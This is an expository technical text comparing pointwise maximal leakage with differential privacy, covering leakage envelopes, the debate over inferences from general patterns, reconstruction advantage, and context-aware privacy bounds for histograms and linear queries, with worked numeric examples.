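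## What does a limit on leakage guarantee, and how does it compare with differential privacy?

PML varies from output to output, but a publisher usually has to promise a limit before knowing which output will appear. Saeidian and colleagues define three such guarantees for a given prior:

- ε-PML means that every output has a PML of at most ε.
- (ε, δ)-PML means that the PML is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
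- The average guarantee means that the Bayes capacity, which is the average over outputs of the largest posterior-to-prior ratio, is at most e^ε.

In the disease survey, where 10% of people are ill, the largest ratio is 2.5 for a report of "diseased" and 1.07 for a report of "healthy". The survey therefore satisfies ε-PML with e^ε = 2.5. If the agency tolerates a failure probability of 0.3, the probability of a "diseased" report, the limit drops to 1.07. The average of the two ratios, weighted by how often each report occurs, is 1.5.

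Under ε-PML, no output multiplies any attacker's expected gain by more than e^ε. If an attacker could correctly guess a fact about the secret with probability p before seeing the output, that probability is at most e^ε · p afterwards. With the survey's limit of e^ε = 2.5, a 10% chance of guessing a respondent's room at the clinic can rise to at most 25%. If the chance was already 40% or more, the limit does not prevent an attacker from becoming certain.

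(ε, δ)-PML gives the same guarantee for most outputs but sets no limit on leakage for the rest. The average guarantee limits only the attacker's average gain, so a rare output may still reveal everything.

### Local differential privacy as a limit for every prior

The definition of local differential privacy (LDP) doesn't mention a prior, whereas a PML guarantee depends on one. Yet a mechanism satisfies ε-LDP exactly when it satisfies ε-PML under every prior. The section on reconstruction proved one direction, by averaging the same inequality over the prior. The converse takes two steps:

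1. Suppose ε-PML holds under every prior. Take any two secrets x and x′, and choose the prior that gives x probability t and x′ probability 1 − t. Then P(y|x) ≤ e^ε · [t · P(y|x) + (1 − t) · P(y|x′)].
2. As t shrinks to zero, the bracket approaches P(y|x′), which leaves the LDP inequality, P(y|x) ≤ e^ε · P(y|x′).

The worst case for LDP is therefore an attacker who is almost sure of one secret and sees an output that points to another. A designer who can rule out such extreme priors gets a lower limit from the same mechanism. If every secret has a probability of at least c, ε-LDP limits the ratio to

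1 / (c + (1 − c) · e^(−ε)).

For the survey, this is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/3) = 2.5, so randomised response reaches the limit exactly.

LDP also treats some very different mechanisms as equally bad. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, compare two mechanisms with four secrets and four outputs. The first publishes the secret. The second excludes a different output for each secret and picks among the other three with equal probability. Neither satisfies LDP for any finite ε, because each has outputs that are possible under one secret and impossible under another. But if all four secrets are equally likely, the ratio is 4 for the first mechanism and 4/3 for the second.

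The second mechanism fails LDP because an attacker might be almost certain of the one secret that the output rules out. Grosse and colleagues therefore study a weaker guarantee, a PML limit that must hold only for priors that give every secret a probability of at least c. With c = 0.1, the largest ratio is 10 for the first mechanism and 3.3 for the second.

This milder guarantee can greatly reduce the number of answers needed for statistics. Under LDP with a small ε, n people's answers are only about as informative as ε²n unprotected answers, so at ε = 0.1 the agency keeps roughly 1% of its effective sample. Suppose instead that there are four possible answers, each with a probability of at least 0.1, and people report only which of two pairs contains their answer. The ratio is then at most 5, without any noise. Grosse and colleagues show that an analyst working under that limit can tell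 two distributions apart with the same number of answers as without privacy, up to a constant factor.

### Databases and dependent records

In their 2023 paper on disclosure prevention, Saeidian and colleagues prove that a mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε-DP) if and only if the PML about every record in the database is at most ε under all priors that make the records independent. Here, neighbouring databases differ by one replaced record.

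The previous section proved that DP implies this limit. The proof of the converse uses another extreme prior, under which the other records almost certainly take particular values and the target's record is almost certainly x′. As these probabilities approach 1, the PML limit becomes the DP inequality for x and x′.

A less extreme prior again lowers the limit. Suppose an agency publishes how many people in a database have some attribute, using Laplace noise with a DP parameter of 1. DP alone limits the ratio for each record to e, or 2.72. If the records are independent and each person has the attribute with a probability between 30% and 70%, the attacker has less to learn, and the formula above with c = 0.3 lowers the limit to 1.79 for the same noise.

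If we drop the word "independent" from the theorem, the condition becomes far stricter. Saeidian and colleagues show that limiting every record's PML under all priors is equivalent to free-lunch privacy, a definition by Kifer and Machanavajjhala that requires

P(y|D) ≤ e^ε · P(y|D′)

for any two databases D and D′, even if they have no record in common. To see why, take two different databases. They must differ in somebody's record, say Bob's. Under a prior that allows almost nothing but these two databases, learning Bob's record means learning which of them is real. Protecting Bob then requires hiding the difference between the whole databases.

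Free-lunch privacy requires so much noise that almost no statistics remain useful. To publish a count for 1,000 people at ε = 0.1, DP needs Laplace noise of scale 10, while free-lunch privacy needs a scale of 10,000 because the count could differ by as much as 1,000 between two databases.

DP can use less noise because its guarantee is weaker when records depend on each other. The factory in the previous section satisfied DP with ε = 0.1, yet one output raised the chance that a worker was ill from 10% to about 94%. DP still protects small groups. If the four records of a household depend on each other but not on anyone else's, changing all four multiplies an output's probability by at most e^(4ε). The PML about each member is then at most 4ε, which at ε = 0.1 allows a ratio of 1.49 instead of 1.11. At the same ε, the bound is too large to be useful when thousands of records depend on each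 other.

Saeidian and colleagues also prove that, for informed adversaries, ε-DP is equivalent to a PML limit of ε under any prior. The next section discusses whether the mechanism is responsible for what less informed attackers can infer from dependent records.

### How merging outputs breaks a guarantee

Saeidian and colleagues noticed a defect in (ε, δ)-PML when they introduced it. *Information Leakage Envelopes* illustrates it with four equally likely secrets and this table:

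| Secret | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| d | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the output | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Largest ratio | 4 | 4 | 10/9 | 10/9 |

Outputs 1 and 2 reveal the secret, but together they appear only 10% of the time. The mechanism therefore satisfies (ε, δ)-PML with ε = log(10/9) and δ = 0.1.

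Suppose someone now merges outputs 1 and 3 into one output, and outputs 2 and 4 into another. Secret d leads to the first merged output with probability 0.6, and the overall probability of that output across the four secrets is 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 6/5. The second merged output has the same ratio because of secret c. Both outputs therefore leak log(6/5), which is more than the promised log(10/9), so the failure probability rises from 0.1 to 1.

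The merging doesn't help an attacker, who could have merged the original outputs alone, and the Bayes capacity falls from 1.4 to 1.2. But the guarantee no longer holds, because the merging spreads a large but rare leak over outputs that were almost harmless. A publisher who certifies a mechanism this way can't be sure that the certificate still holds after somebody rounds the results or groups them into categories.

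Saeidian and colleagues responded in 2022 with event maximal leakage, which requires a PML of at most ε for every output that post-processing could produce with a probability of at least δ. This is easy to check. For each secret, we take the outputs that favour it most until their total probability is δ, splitting the last one at random if necessary, and calculate the ratio for the combined output. In the example with δ = 0.1, the largest ratio is 2.44.

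Event maximal leakage survives post-processing, but its δ does not bound the probability that an output exceeds the limit. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss and the mechanism reports it correctly with probability 0.6. Both reports have a ratio of 1.2. Each occurs with probability 0.5, so at δ = 0.6 neither is frequent enough to count on its own, and the worst combined output has a ratio of 1.13. The mechanism therefore meets a limit of 1.13, even though both reports exceed it.

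### What δ means in differential privacy

*Information Leakage Envelopes* explains that the δ in (ε, δ)-DP can be much smaller than the probability that the limit ε fails. Many people wrongly read δ as that probability.

The disease survey is an example. A diseased person reports "diseased" with probability 0.75 and a healthy person does so with probability 0.25. At ε = ln 2.9, the smallest δ that satisfies the local version of the definition is

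0.75 − 2.9 × 0.25 = 0.025.

But people report truthfully 75% of the time, and every truthful report is three times as likely under the true status as under the other, a ratio above the limit of 2.9. The limit therefore fails with probability 0.75, not 0.025.

The two numbers differ because δ weights each failure by its size. An output that exceeds the limit contributes its probability multiplied by 1 − e^ε / (its ratio). In the survey, this contribution is 0.75 × (1 − 2.9/3), again 0.025. δ can therefore be small even when small violations are common.

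DP does limit the probability of larger violations. The ratio exceeds e^(2ε) with probability at most δ / (1 − e^(−ε)). This helps somewhat when ε is small, but doubling ε squares the limit on the ratio. At ε = 4, it rises from about 55 to about 3,000.

In 2008, Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a version of DP in which δ really is the probability that the guarantee fails. Researchers seldom use it, because post-processing can break it in the same way that it can break (ε, δ)-PML.

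### The leakage envelope

*Information Leakage Envelopes* looks for a guarantee that still holds after post-processing and whose δ is at least the failure probability. It first tries two adaptations of the differential privacy formula.

The first definition gives each output with a PML above ε a penalty of 1 − e^ε / (the output's ratio) and averages the penalties over all outputs. In the four-output example at ε = log(10/9), the average is 0.1 × (1 − (10/9)/4), or 0.0722. The merging raises it to 1 − (10/9)/(6/5), or 0.0741, so this definition fails the post-processing test.

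The second penalises individual pairs of secrets and outputs. It takes the largest value of P(E|x) − e^ε · P(E) over all secrets x and sets of outputs E. Post-processing can't raise this value, but the value has no fixed relation to the failure probability. In the example, the failure probability is 0.1 at both ε = log(10/9) and ε = log 3, while the formula gives 0.144 at the first ε and 0.05 at the second.

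The envelope builds post-processing into the definition instead:

1. For a given ε, consider every possible post-processing of the output, random or not, and find the highest probability with which the PML can exceed ε.
2. For a given δ, the envelope is the smallest ε for which that probability is at most δ.

Leaving the output unchanged counts as post-processing, so δ also limits the failure probability of the original output. Processing an already processed output is also post-processing of the original, so the guarantee still holds.

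In the four-output example, the envelope at δ = 0.1 is log 4, the most that any mechanism can leak about four equally likely secrets. Relabelling 1% of the cases of output 3 as output 1 raises the total probability of outputs 1 and 2 to 0.1045, just over the tolerated 0.1, and leaves both with ratios of at least 3.74. Relabelling a smaller share brings the ratio closer to 4. A slightly larger δ doesn't help much, because relabelling can still give a ratio of 2.96 at δ = 0.15. Ignoring a small set of bad outputs therefore doesn't work, because post-processing can make the set slightly larger without making its outputs much safer.

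It is hard to search over every post-processing, but the Bayes capacity C provides an upper limit. The average ratio is C, so the ratio can't exceed C/δ with a probability above δ. Post-processing never raises C, which gives

envelope ≤ log(C/δ).

If the mechanism satisfies ε-PML, ε is also an upper limit on the envelope. C is at most the number of possible outputs, so a rule that sorts people into ten categories has a ratio of at most 1,000, except with a probability of 1%. This limit holds for any secret, even if the rule adds no noise, but it is loose.

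### Randomised response and Gaussian noise

For the disease survey, the envelope and the DP parameter behave quite differently as δ grows:

| δ | Limit e^ε under (ε, δ)-LDP | Envelope, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | between 1.64 and 2.5 |

The envelope stays at log 2.5 until δ exceeds 0.3, the probability of a "diseased" report. Above 0.3, *Information Leakage Envelopes* gives only upper and lower limits on the envelope, and conjectures that the lower one is exact. A health agency gains nothing by tolerating failures at any probability it would accept. If half the population had the disease, both reports would have a ratio of 1.5, and the envelope would be log 1.5 for every δ. The envelope is also constant for any other mechanism whose outputs all leak equally, including some that researchers have designed for PML.

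Tolerating failures matters more when no finite ε-PML guarantee exists, as in the earlier example where the secret and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution. The Bayes capacity is infinite in that example, so log(C/δ) is no help. Saeidian (2026), in *On the Information Leakage Envelope of the Gaussian Mechanism*, works out the envelope for post-processing that uses no randomness. If δ is below 0.5 and the variance of the secret is at most three times that of the noise, it is

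log(2/δ).

The post-processing that reaches this value reports only whether the output is in the left tail, in the right tail or in between, where each tail has probability δ/2. An extremely large secret almost always puts the output in the right tail, so the ratio for that tail is 1 / (δ/2), which is 200 at δ = 0.01. Without post-processing, the ratio has a probability of 0.01 of exceeding 39.

The formula doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so adding more doesn't lower this envelope. However strong the noise, a large enough secret still ends up in the tail. The attacker who benefits is betting on values that are almost impossible under the prior, and a designer may reasonably ignore that attacker. Saeidian extends the result, for small enough δ, to strongly log-concave priors, whose tails fall off at least as fast as some normal distribution's. Random post-processing could only raise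 the leakage, so log(2/δ) is a lower bound on the full envelope.

### Attackers who want to avoid mistakes

Information density is log(P(x|y) / P(x)). PML is its largest value for a given output, so ε-PML limits how far the probability of any secret can rise. It sets no separate limit on how far a probability can fall.

Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Information Density Bounds for Privacy*, show which attackers benefit from such a fall. These attackers have a non-negative cost for each guess and secret, and want to keep the expected cost low. Pointwise maximal cost (PMC) is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can cut it:

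PMC(y) = log of the maximum, over all secrets x, of P(x) / P(x|y).

Suppose an insurer sells a policy that costs it money only if the customer has the disease. A survey report of "healthy" lowers the probability of disease from 10% to 3.57%, so the insurer's expected cost falls by a factor of 2.8. The insurer learns a good deal from this report, even though it is almost harmless by PML, with a ratio of only 1.07.

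Combining the two limits leads back to LDP. Here are the ratios for each report:

| Report | PML ratio | PMC ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diseased" | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| "Healthy" | 1.07 | 2.8 | 3 |

The product is 3 in both rows because P(y|x) / P(y|x′) equals P(y|x) / P(y) times P(y) / P(y|x′). So if the PML is at most ε₁ and the PMC is at most ε₂, the mechanism satisfies LDP with ε = ε₁ + ε₂. Saeidian and colleagues prove that a mechanism satisfies LDP for some finite ε if and only if both its PML and its PMC have finite limits.

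This is why LDP does not allow an output to rule out any secret. If an output excludes one of 1,000 equally likely secrets and leaves the rest equally likely, its PML is only log(1000/999), but its PMC is infinite because an attacker who faced a cost only under the excluded secret now faces none.

In their 2022 paper, Saeidian and colleagues suggested that a lower limit on information density might be unnecessary, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and a fall in one raises others. That is true if ε is small enough. Under ε-PML, the secrets other than x can have a total probability of at most e^ε · (1 − P(x)). If this bound is below 1, some probability must remain for x. In the survey, keeping the disease from being ruled out in this way would require e^ε below 1.11. With many possible secrets, the threshold is so close to 1 that few useful mechanisms would meet it. Whether to impose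 the lower limit depends on whether ruling out a secret could do harm.

### What differential privacy makes easier

A DP guarantee depends only on the mechanism, so it still holds if the population changes or the designer misjudges the prior. A PML guarantee for one prior can fail in either case. For example, the survey's limit of 2.5 fails if the disease rate is 1% instead of 10%.

DP also makes it easy to track the total privacy loss over several releases. If two mechanisms satisfy DP with ε₁ and ε₂, their combined output satisfies it with ε₁ + ε₂, and tighter bounds exist for long sequences such as model training. PML guarantees also add up, but only if the second guarantee holds for an attacker who has already seen the first output, whatever that output was.

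Two releases that each meet a limit under the original prior can together exceed the product of those limits. Suppose the secret consists of two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bits are equal for 98% of people. Publishing either bit alone always has a ratio of 2. If these limits combined like DP limits, publishing both bits would have a ratio of at most 4. But only 1% of people have the bits 1 and 0, so for them publishing both has a ratio of 100. After seeing their first bit, the attacker gives the true value of the second a probability of only 2%, so the second release has a ratio of 50 instead of 2.

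Under the proper condition on the second release, Saeidian and colleagues prove that (ε₁, δ₁)-PML and (ε₂, δ₂)-PML combine to give a bound of ε₁ + ε₂ that fails with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂. The rule for event maximal leakage is more complicated, with an extra term that depends on the rarest secret. For the envelope, the only known general rule adds the maximal leakages and then adds log(1/δ) once.

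The average guarantee comes closest to DP in convenience, because Bayes capacity doesn't depend on how likely each possible secret is, and the capacity of two separate releases is at most the product of their capacities. Publishing either of the two bits alone has a capacity of 2, and publishing both has a capacity of 4. But that average includes a ratio of 100 for the 2% of people whose bits differ.

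## Should inferences from general patterns count as leakage?

Suppose an insurer knows that Bob smokes and thinks a smoker's lifetime risk of lung cancer is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. It therefore puts Bob's risk at 8%. A large study then finds that smoking causes cancer and that the higher figure is right, so the insurer raises its estimate to 15% and charges Bob more. An attacker who gains only if Bob develops cancer now expects to gain about 1.9 times as much as before, even though Bob took no part in the study and it held no record of his to protect.

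*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) holds that such an inference does not violate anyone's privacy. In its version of the story, the smoker, Rick, does take part in the study, but the result would have been almost the same without him. Sauer (2025), in *Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, calls it a "privacy fallacy" to treat such inferences as a breach.

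*Inferential or Differential* (2012) takes the opposite view and criticises differential privacy (DP) for allowing such inferences. Suppose 1,000 people in a database match Bob's public description, and 900 of them have a sensitive condition. If a server adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to each count, the ratio of the noisy counts is typically within about two percentage points of 90%. An attacker can then be about 90% confident that Bob has the condition, even though both noisy counts satisfy DP.

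### Dalenius's aim

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) traces the stricter standard to a 1977 paper by the statistician Tore Dalenius. As the 2010 paper words the standard, access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not learn without it. The insurer's new estimate of Bob's risk does not meet this standard.

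Smith (2014), in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, considers this account unfair to Dalenius. Dalenius did define disclosure this way, but he rejected the goal of eliminating it, which he thought might require eliminating statistics altogether. He wanted to weigh the amount of disclosure against the benefit of publishing.

Dwork and Naor prove that no useful release can meet the strict standard. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database reveals the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

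The proof turns this parable into a general recipe:

1. A useful release answers some questions whose answers the attacker could not have predicted.
2. Somebody who knows the data converts these answers into a random-looking key, and uses the key to encrypt a secret about a person.
3. The attacker receives the encrypted secret, which is useless without the key.
4. After the release, the attacker reads the answers, rebuilds the key and decrypts the secret.

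For example, suppose an agency is about to publish a count that ends in 4821, and nobody can predict those digits. Someone who knows the count adds Bob's PIN, 3150, to those digits and tells the attacker that the sum is 7971. Until the agency publishes the count, every PIN is equally consistent with this hint. Afterwards, the attacker subtracts 4821 from 7971 to get the PIN.

The theorem requires the useful answers to have at least three times as many bits of unpredictability as the secret's length in bits, plus a margin. It also assumes that the release alone does not reveal the secret. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack if they remain useful, because error-correcting codes let the attacker rebuild the same key from approximate answers.

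Encryption can meet a similar standard because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but with a public database, the analyst and the attacker may be the same person. Dwork and Naor admit that the attacker in their proof is "arguably contrived". Their theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible hint, but it doesn't show that real attackers usually have the hints that would defeat one.

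A release can limit an attacker's gain even when it can't prevent it. Smith shows that leakage about any correlated secret is at most the mechanism's capacity, whatever correlations people discover later. If the published average height could take 20 different values, publishing it multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing Terry Gross's height by at most 20 on average.

### Two ways to measure what a release changed

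The measures in the previous sections compare the attacker's expected gain before and after the release. For the insurer who was unsure about smoking, they count the rise from 8% to 15% as leakage.

Under the causal reading from an earlier section, DP instead compares an analysis that includes the target's record with the same analysis run without it or with another record in its place. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's own information caused it. Bob's higher premium is not a breach by this standard, because the study would have had the same result whatever his record contained.

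This comparison lets researchers publish general findings. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) warns that blocking all statistical inferences about individuals would prevent most scientific research. It also reports that newcomers to DP can find it contradictory that DP permits such inferences, and that this was debated when the Census Bureau adopted DP for the 2020 census.

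### Features with few likely values

In their 2023 paper on disclosure prevention, Saeidian and colleagues keep the before-and-after comparison but start from the true distribution of the data. An attacker who knows that distribution already knows that smokers have a 15% risk, so they learn almost nothing new about Bob from an accurate study. In a similar example about lung disease and insurance, Saeidian and colleagues conclude that the insurer does not violate Bob's privacy, whether or not he took part in the study.

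Their general rule depends on how predictable a feature of the secret is. Min-entropy measures this as −log of the probability of the feature's most likely value. They call features with low min-entropy global and allow a mechanism to reveal them. For example, the rounded average of a large random sample is global because someone who knows the distribution can predict it almost perfectly. Features with high min-entropy are local and need protection. The first person's entry in the database is usually local, since a larger sample makes it no easier to predict.

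They prove that a mechanism that satisfies ε-PML under the true distribution does not disclose any feature whose min-entropy exceeds ε. Disclosing a feature here means making the attacker certain of its value, or arbitrarily close to certain. A min-entropy above ε means that the feature's most likely value has a probability below 1/e^ε. Since an output multiplies the probability of each value by at most e^ε, no value can reach a probability of 1.

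The theorem also covers attackers with mistaken beliefs, provided that they consider the same secrets possible, because whether an output makes a feature certain depends on which secrets it rules out, not on how likely the attacker thought each one was. The theorem assumes a finite number of possible secrets. If the designer doesn't know the true distribution, the PML limit must hold for every distribution in a set that includes the true one.

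A mechanism can answer some questions without noise. Suppose a database has 200 independent records, each belonging to a woman with probability 0.3, and someone asks whether it contains more than 20 women. The answer is almost certainly yes, and a "yes" has a PML below 10^−10. A "no" would leak far more, but its probability is less than one in 10 billion.

### Does the theorem protect a yes-or-no fact?

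One answer to a yes-or-no question always has a probability of at least one half, so the theorem can't protect any such fact unless e^ε is below 2. The limit is much stricter when one answer is rare. For a disease that affects 10% of people, e^ε has to be below 1.11, the same threshold as in the previous section, and for one that affects 1%, it has to be below 1.01.

The disease survey has a limit of 2.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Another mechanism with the same limit shows what can go wrong. Suppose a clinic publishes "healthy" for two thirds of its healthy patients, chosen at random, and "no result" for everyone else. If 10% of patients are ill, the results are as follows:

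| Published result | Share of patients | Chance of disease | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | 60% | 0% | 1.11 |
| "No result" | 40% | 25% | 2.5 |

The clinic reveals the status of 60% of its patients with certainty. But nobody's chance of disease rises above 25%, and no mechanism with the same PML limit could raise it further. If being ill is the sensitive answer, the limit protects it directly, even though the theorem doesn't apply. That protection disappears if the sensitive answer starts with a probability of 40% or more.

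The labels "global" and "local" are misleading for facts such as a rare diagnosis. The diagnosis describes one person rather than the population, but the feature has low min-entropy because guessing "healthy" is nearly always right. A designer who wants to protect the few people with the diagnosis should look at the probability of the diagnosis instead of the min-entropy of the whole feature.

Avoiding certainty is also a weak requirement. Saeidian and colleagues prove that a mechanism discloses nothing, in their sense, if it satisfies local differential privacy for any finite ε. The survey meets this condition, but a report of "healthy" still makes the attacker 96.4% sure that the respondent is healthy.

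### Reconstruction advantage

Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, develop a measure based on the record-swap comparison. They allow the attacker to know something about the target, such as the target's age and postcode, and keep the rest of the dataset fixed. Reconstruction advantage (RAD) is the difference between an attack's success rates in two experiments:

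- **Target's record included.** Draw the target's record from the population and run the mechanism on a dataset that contains it. The attack succeeds if it reconstructs the record to within an error η.
- **Another record included.** Draw a second record independently and use it in place of the target's. The attacker sees the new output, still has the same knowledge about the target, and again tries to reconstruct the target's record.

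If RAD is zero or negative, including the target's record did not help the attack. In the disease survey, two simple attacks give these results:

| Attack | Success with the target's report | Success with another person's report | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "healthy" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Guess the reported status | 75% | 66% | 0.09 |

The attack with the higher success rate has no advantage because it ignores the report.

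RAD has a simple upper limit:

RAD ≤ TV · (1 − κ′).

Here TV is the total variation distance, the most that changing one record can alter the probability of any set of outputs. κ′ is the probability that two records drawn independently from the population are identical. The proof has three steps:

1. If the two records are identical, the two experiments are the same and contribute nothing to RAD.
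2. If they differ, the datasets differ in one record. For a given target and given knowledge about them, the attack's success rate can then differ by at most TV.
3. The records differ with probability 1 − κ′, so the average difference is at most TV · (1 − κ′).

For the survey, TV is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and κ′ is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. The limit is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.09, and the second attack reaches it. Under (ε, δ)-DP, TV is at most the limit on membership advantage given in an earlier section, which is 0.46 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.

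This limit holds whatever the attacker knows about the target, so it can be far too high for an attacker who knows nothing specific. With ten equally likely records and ε = 1, it is 0.42, whereas Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove a limit of 0.13 if such an attacker must guess the record exactly.

They also find the attack with the largest RAD for any mechanism, prior and kind of knowledge. After an output y, it gives each guess w a score:

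Σ P(x) · [P(y|x) − P(y)], summed over records x that fit the attacker's knowledge and lie within η of w.

The attack then chooses the guess with the highest score. After a survey report of "diseased", the guess "diseased" scores 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.3) = 0.045, while "healthy" scores −0.045. The calculation is the same as for posterior vulnerability under the reconstruction gain, except that P(y|x) − P(y) replaces P(y|x). An output therefore counts in favour of a record only if that record makes the output more likely than usual.

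### Attackers who already know something about the target

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues developed RAD because they consider reconstruction robustness (ReRo) unreliable. ReRo limits an attack's raw success rate, which can be high even when the attacker learns nothing from the output. In the simplest case, an attacker who already knows the target's whole record repeats it, which gives a raw success rate of 1 and a RAD of 0.

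They also tested a more realistic attack that ignores the output. It trains a separate model on 49,000 public records, then predicts a person's sensitive attribute from their other fields. Its success rate was 0.81 for race in a census dataset and 0.73 for ethnicity in a dataset of Texas hospital patients. RAD was 0 in both cases.

Another experiment used image classifiers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with 100 steps of full-batch DP-SGD. The attacker knew 999 of the images, and the last was equally likely to be any of eight candidates. An attacker with no further knowledge stayed within the published ReRo bound. Attackers who knew the target image's label exceeded it, and so did attackers who knew the whole image and tested whether it was in the data.

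The membership attack's raw success rate exceeded 60% with ε no higher than 4. At ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the bound 1 − f(κ) from the section on reconstruction is about 41% for a baseline of one in eight. The corresponding limit on RAD is about 0.31, and the measured RAD stayed within its limits for all three kinds of attacker.

These results show that the bound fails when its baseline leaves out what the attacker knows, but they don't show a fault in before-and-after comparisons. If a label narrows the eight candidates to two, the baseline should rise from 1/8 to 1/2, and the bound at ε = 4 then becomes 82%. If the attacker already knows the whole image, the baseline is 1 and the bound rules out nothing. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) makes this correction by requiring the baseline to reflect the attack's side information. It warns that otherwise a high raw success rate may mostly reflect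 how the researchers set up the test.

Subtracting the corrected baseline also gives a score of zero to the attacker who repeats a known record and to the one who ignores the output. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) takes this approach and measures how far a release raises the attacker's success above a baseline. Its more precise calculation lowers the estimated worst-case reconstruction risk of the 2020 US census release by up to 33%.

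The same distinction matters when choosing how much noise to add. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues calculate that 100 steps of DP-SGD need a noise level of σ = 22 to keep RAD at or below 0.1 for ten equally likely records. The older bound requires a noise level of about 23 to keep raw success at or below 20%, which is also ten points above the baseline. When both limits allow the same increase, using RAD therefore requires only slightly less noise in this case. A limit of 0.1 on raw success would be much stricter, since guessing alone already succeeds 10% of the time.

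### What the attacker knows before the release

The two comparisons differ less than the smoking example suggests. In the RAD experiments, the attacker knows every record except the target's. An attacker who knew that much about the smoking study could already calculate that smokers have a higher risk, so even a before-and-after comparison would show almost no gain from the published result.

When the adversary is informed and the records are independent, the largest RAD is at least the difference between posterior and prior vulnerability. If another person's record replaces the target's, the output contains no new information about the target, so no attack can beat the prior vulnerability. RAD therefore never subtracts more than the prior vulnerability.

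RAD can be larger, because the attack may do worse with another person's report than the attacker could do by ignoring it. In the survey, the exact-guess leakage is 0 but the largest RAD is 0.09. An attacker who only wants to guess a respondent's status correctly would not use the attack that achieves this RAD, since always guessing "healthy" succeeds more often.

Choosing a baseline therefore largely means choosing what general knowledge to assume the attacker has before the release. If the baseline is the insurer's actual prior, the estimate rises from 8% to 15%. If it is the true risk for smokers, or is based on all the other records, the estimate barely rises. The record-swap comparison is the relevant one for a person deciding whether to take part in the study. A publisher who wants to know what the insurer will learn about smokers needs the insurer's actual prior.

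### Harm to people outside the dataset

The record-swap comparison gives zero for everyone outside the dataset, however much an attacker learns about them. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) shows that an attacker can easily make inferences about such people in practice. In its experiments, a classifier trained under DP is used to predict private information about people who contributed no data. The predictions work because these people resemble those in the training set.

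RAD can also be small for people in the dataset when their secret is spread over many records, as in the earlier example where a hospital count reveals Bob's sensitive attribute. Likewise, each participant's own data made almost no difference in the smoking study, but the insurer would have learned nothing from the study if all of them had refused to take part.

Measuring gain against an attacker who already knows the true distribution also hides some harm. Bob pays more because a real insurer learned of the risk from the study, and he is worse off even though a perfectly informed insurer would have charged him the higher price all along. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) acknowledges that such an inference might feel like a privacy harm to someone who didn't know that their public information was related to a sensitive trait.

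*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) agrees that general findings can cause harm, but argues that statistical agencies should deal with that harm separately from the confidentiality of records. For example, an agency might withdraw a data product on policy grounds because foreign intelligence agencies were misusing it, even if they had learned only general patterns. Separating the two requires telling how much of an inference comes from a person's participation, which RAD makes possible. A rule against charging smokers more would be the useful protection for Bob, because adding enough noise to hide the link between smoking and cancer would defeat the purpose of the study.

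## How is leakage computed for statistics and estimated for trained models?

A publisher who knows the mechanism and can make some assumptions about the data can often calculate the leakage directly. For example, a publisher might release a histogram, which counts the people in each of several groups, with Laplace noise of scale b added to every count. Replacing one person's record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Each change multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^(1/b), so the release satisfies ε-DP with ε = 2/b.

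*A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* adds two assumptions: the records are independent, and each person has a probability of at least α of belonging to each group. The PML about any record is then at most

ε − log(1 − α + α · e^ε), where ε = 2/b.

This is the earlier limit for secrets with a minimum probability, written as a logarithm with α in place of c. It follows because the overall probability of an output is a weighted average over the groups a person might belong to. The group that makes the output most likely has a weight of at least α, and every other group makes the output at least e^(−ε) times as likely as that group does.

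With four equally likely groups and a noise scale of b = 2, DP alone limits the ratio to e, or 2.72. The new bound is 0.64, which limits the ratio to 1.90. An agency that would accept a ratio of 2.72 can therefore reduce the noise scale from 2 to about 1.08.

The saving depends on α. If one group turns out to be extremely rare, the ratio under the reduced noise can reach 6.4. The saving also nearly disappears in tables with many groups, because α can't exceed 1 divided by the number of groups. With 100 groups and b = 2, the bound falls only from 1 to 0.98.

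A linear query is a weighted sum of these counts, such as the number of people over 60 or the difference between two regions. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering, 2026) extends the result to any set of linear queries. One of its test cases has eight groups and eight queries. The first query is the total, the second subtracts the last four groups from the first four, and the others compare smaller and smaller blocks. Moving one person to another group can change the answers by 6 in total, so noise of scale 1 gives ε = 6, which allows a ratio of 403. If all eight groups are equally likely, the paper's formula gives a PML limit of 1.70, which allows a ratio of 5.5.

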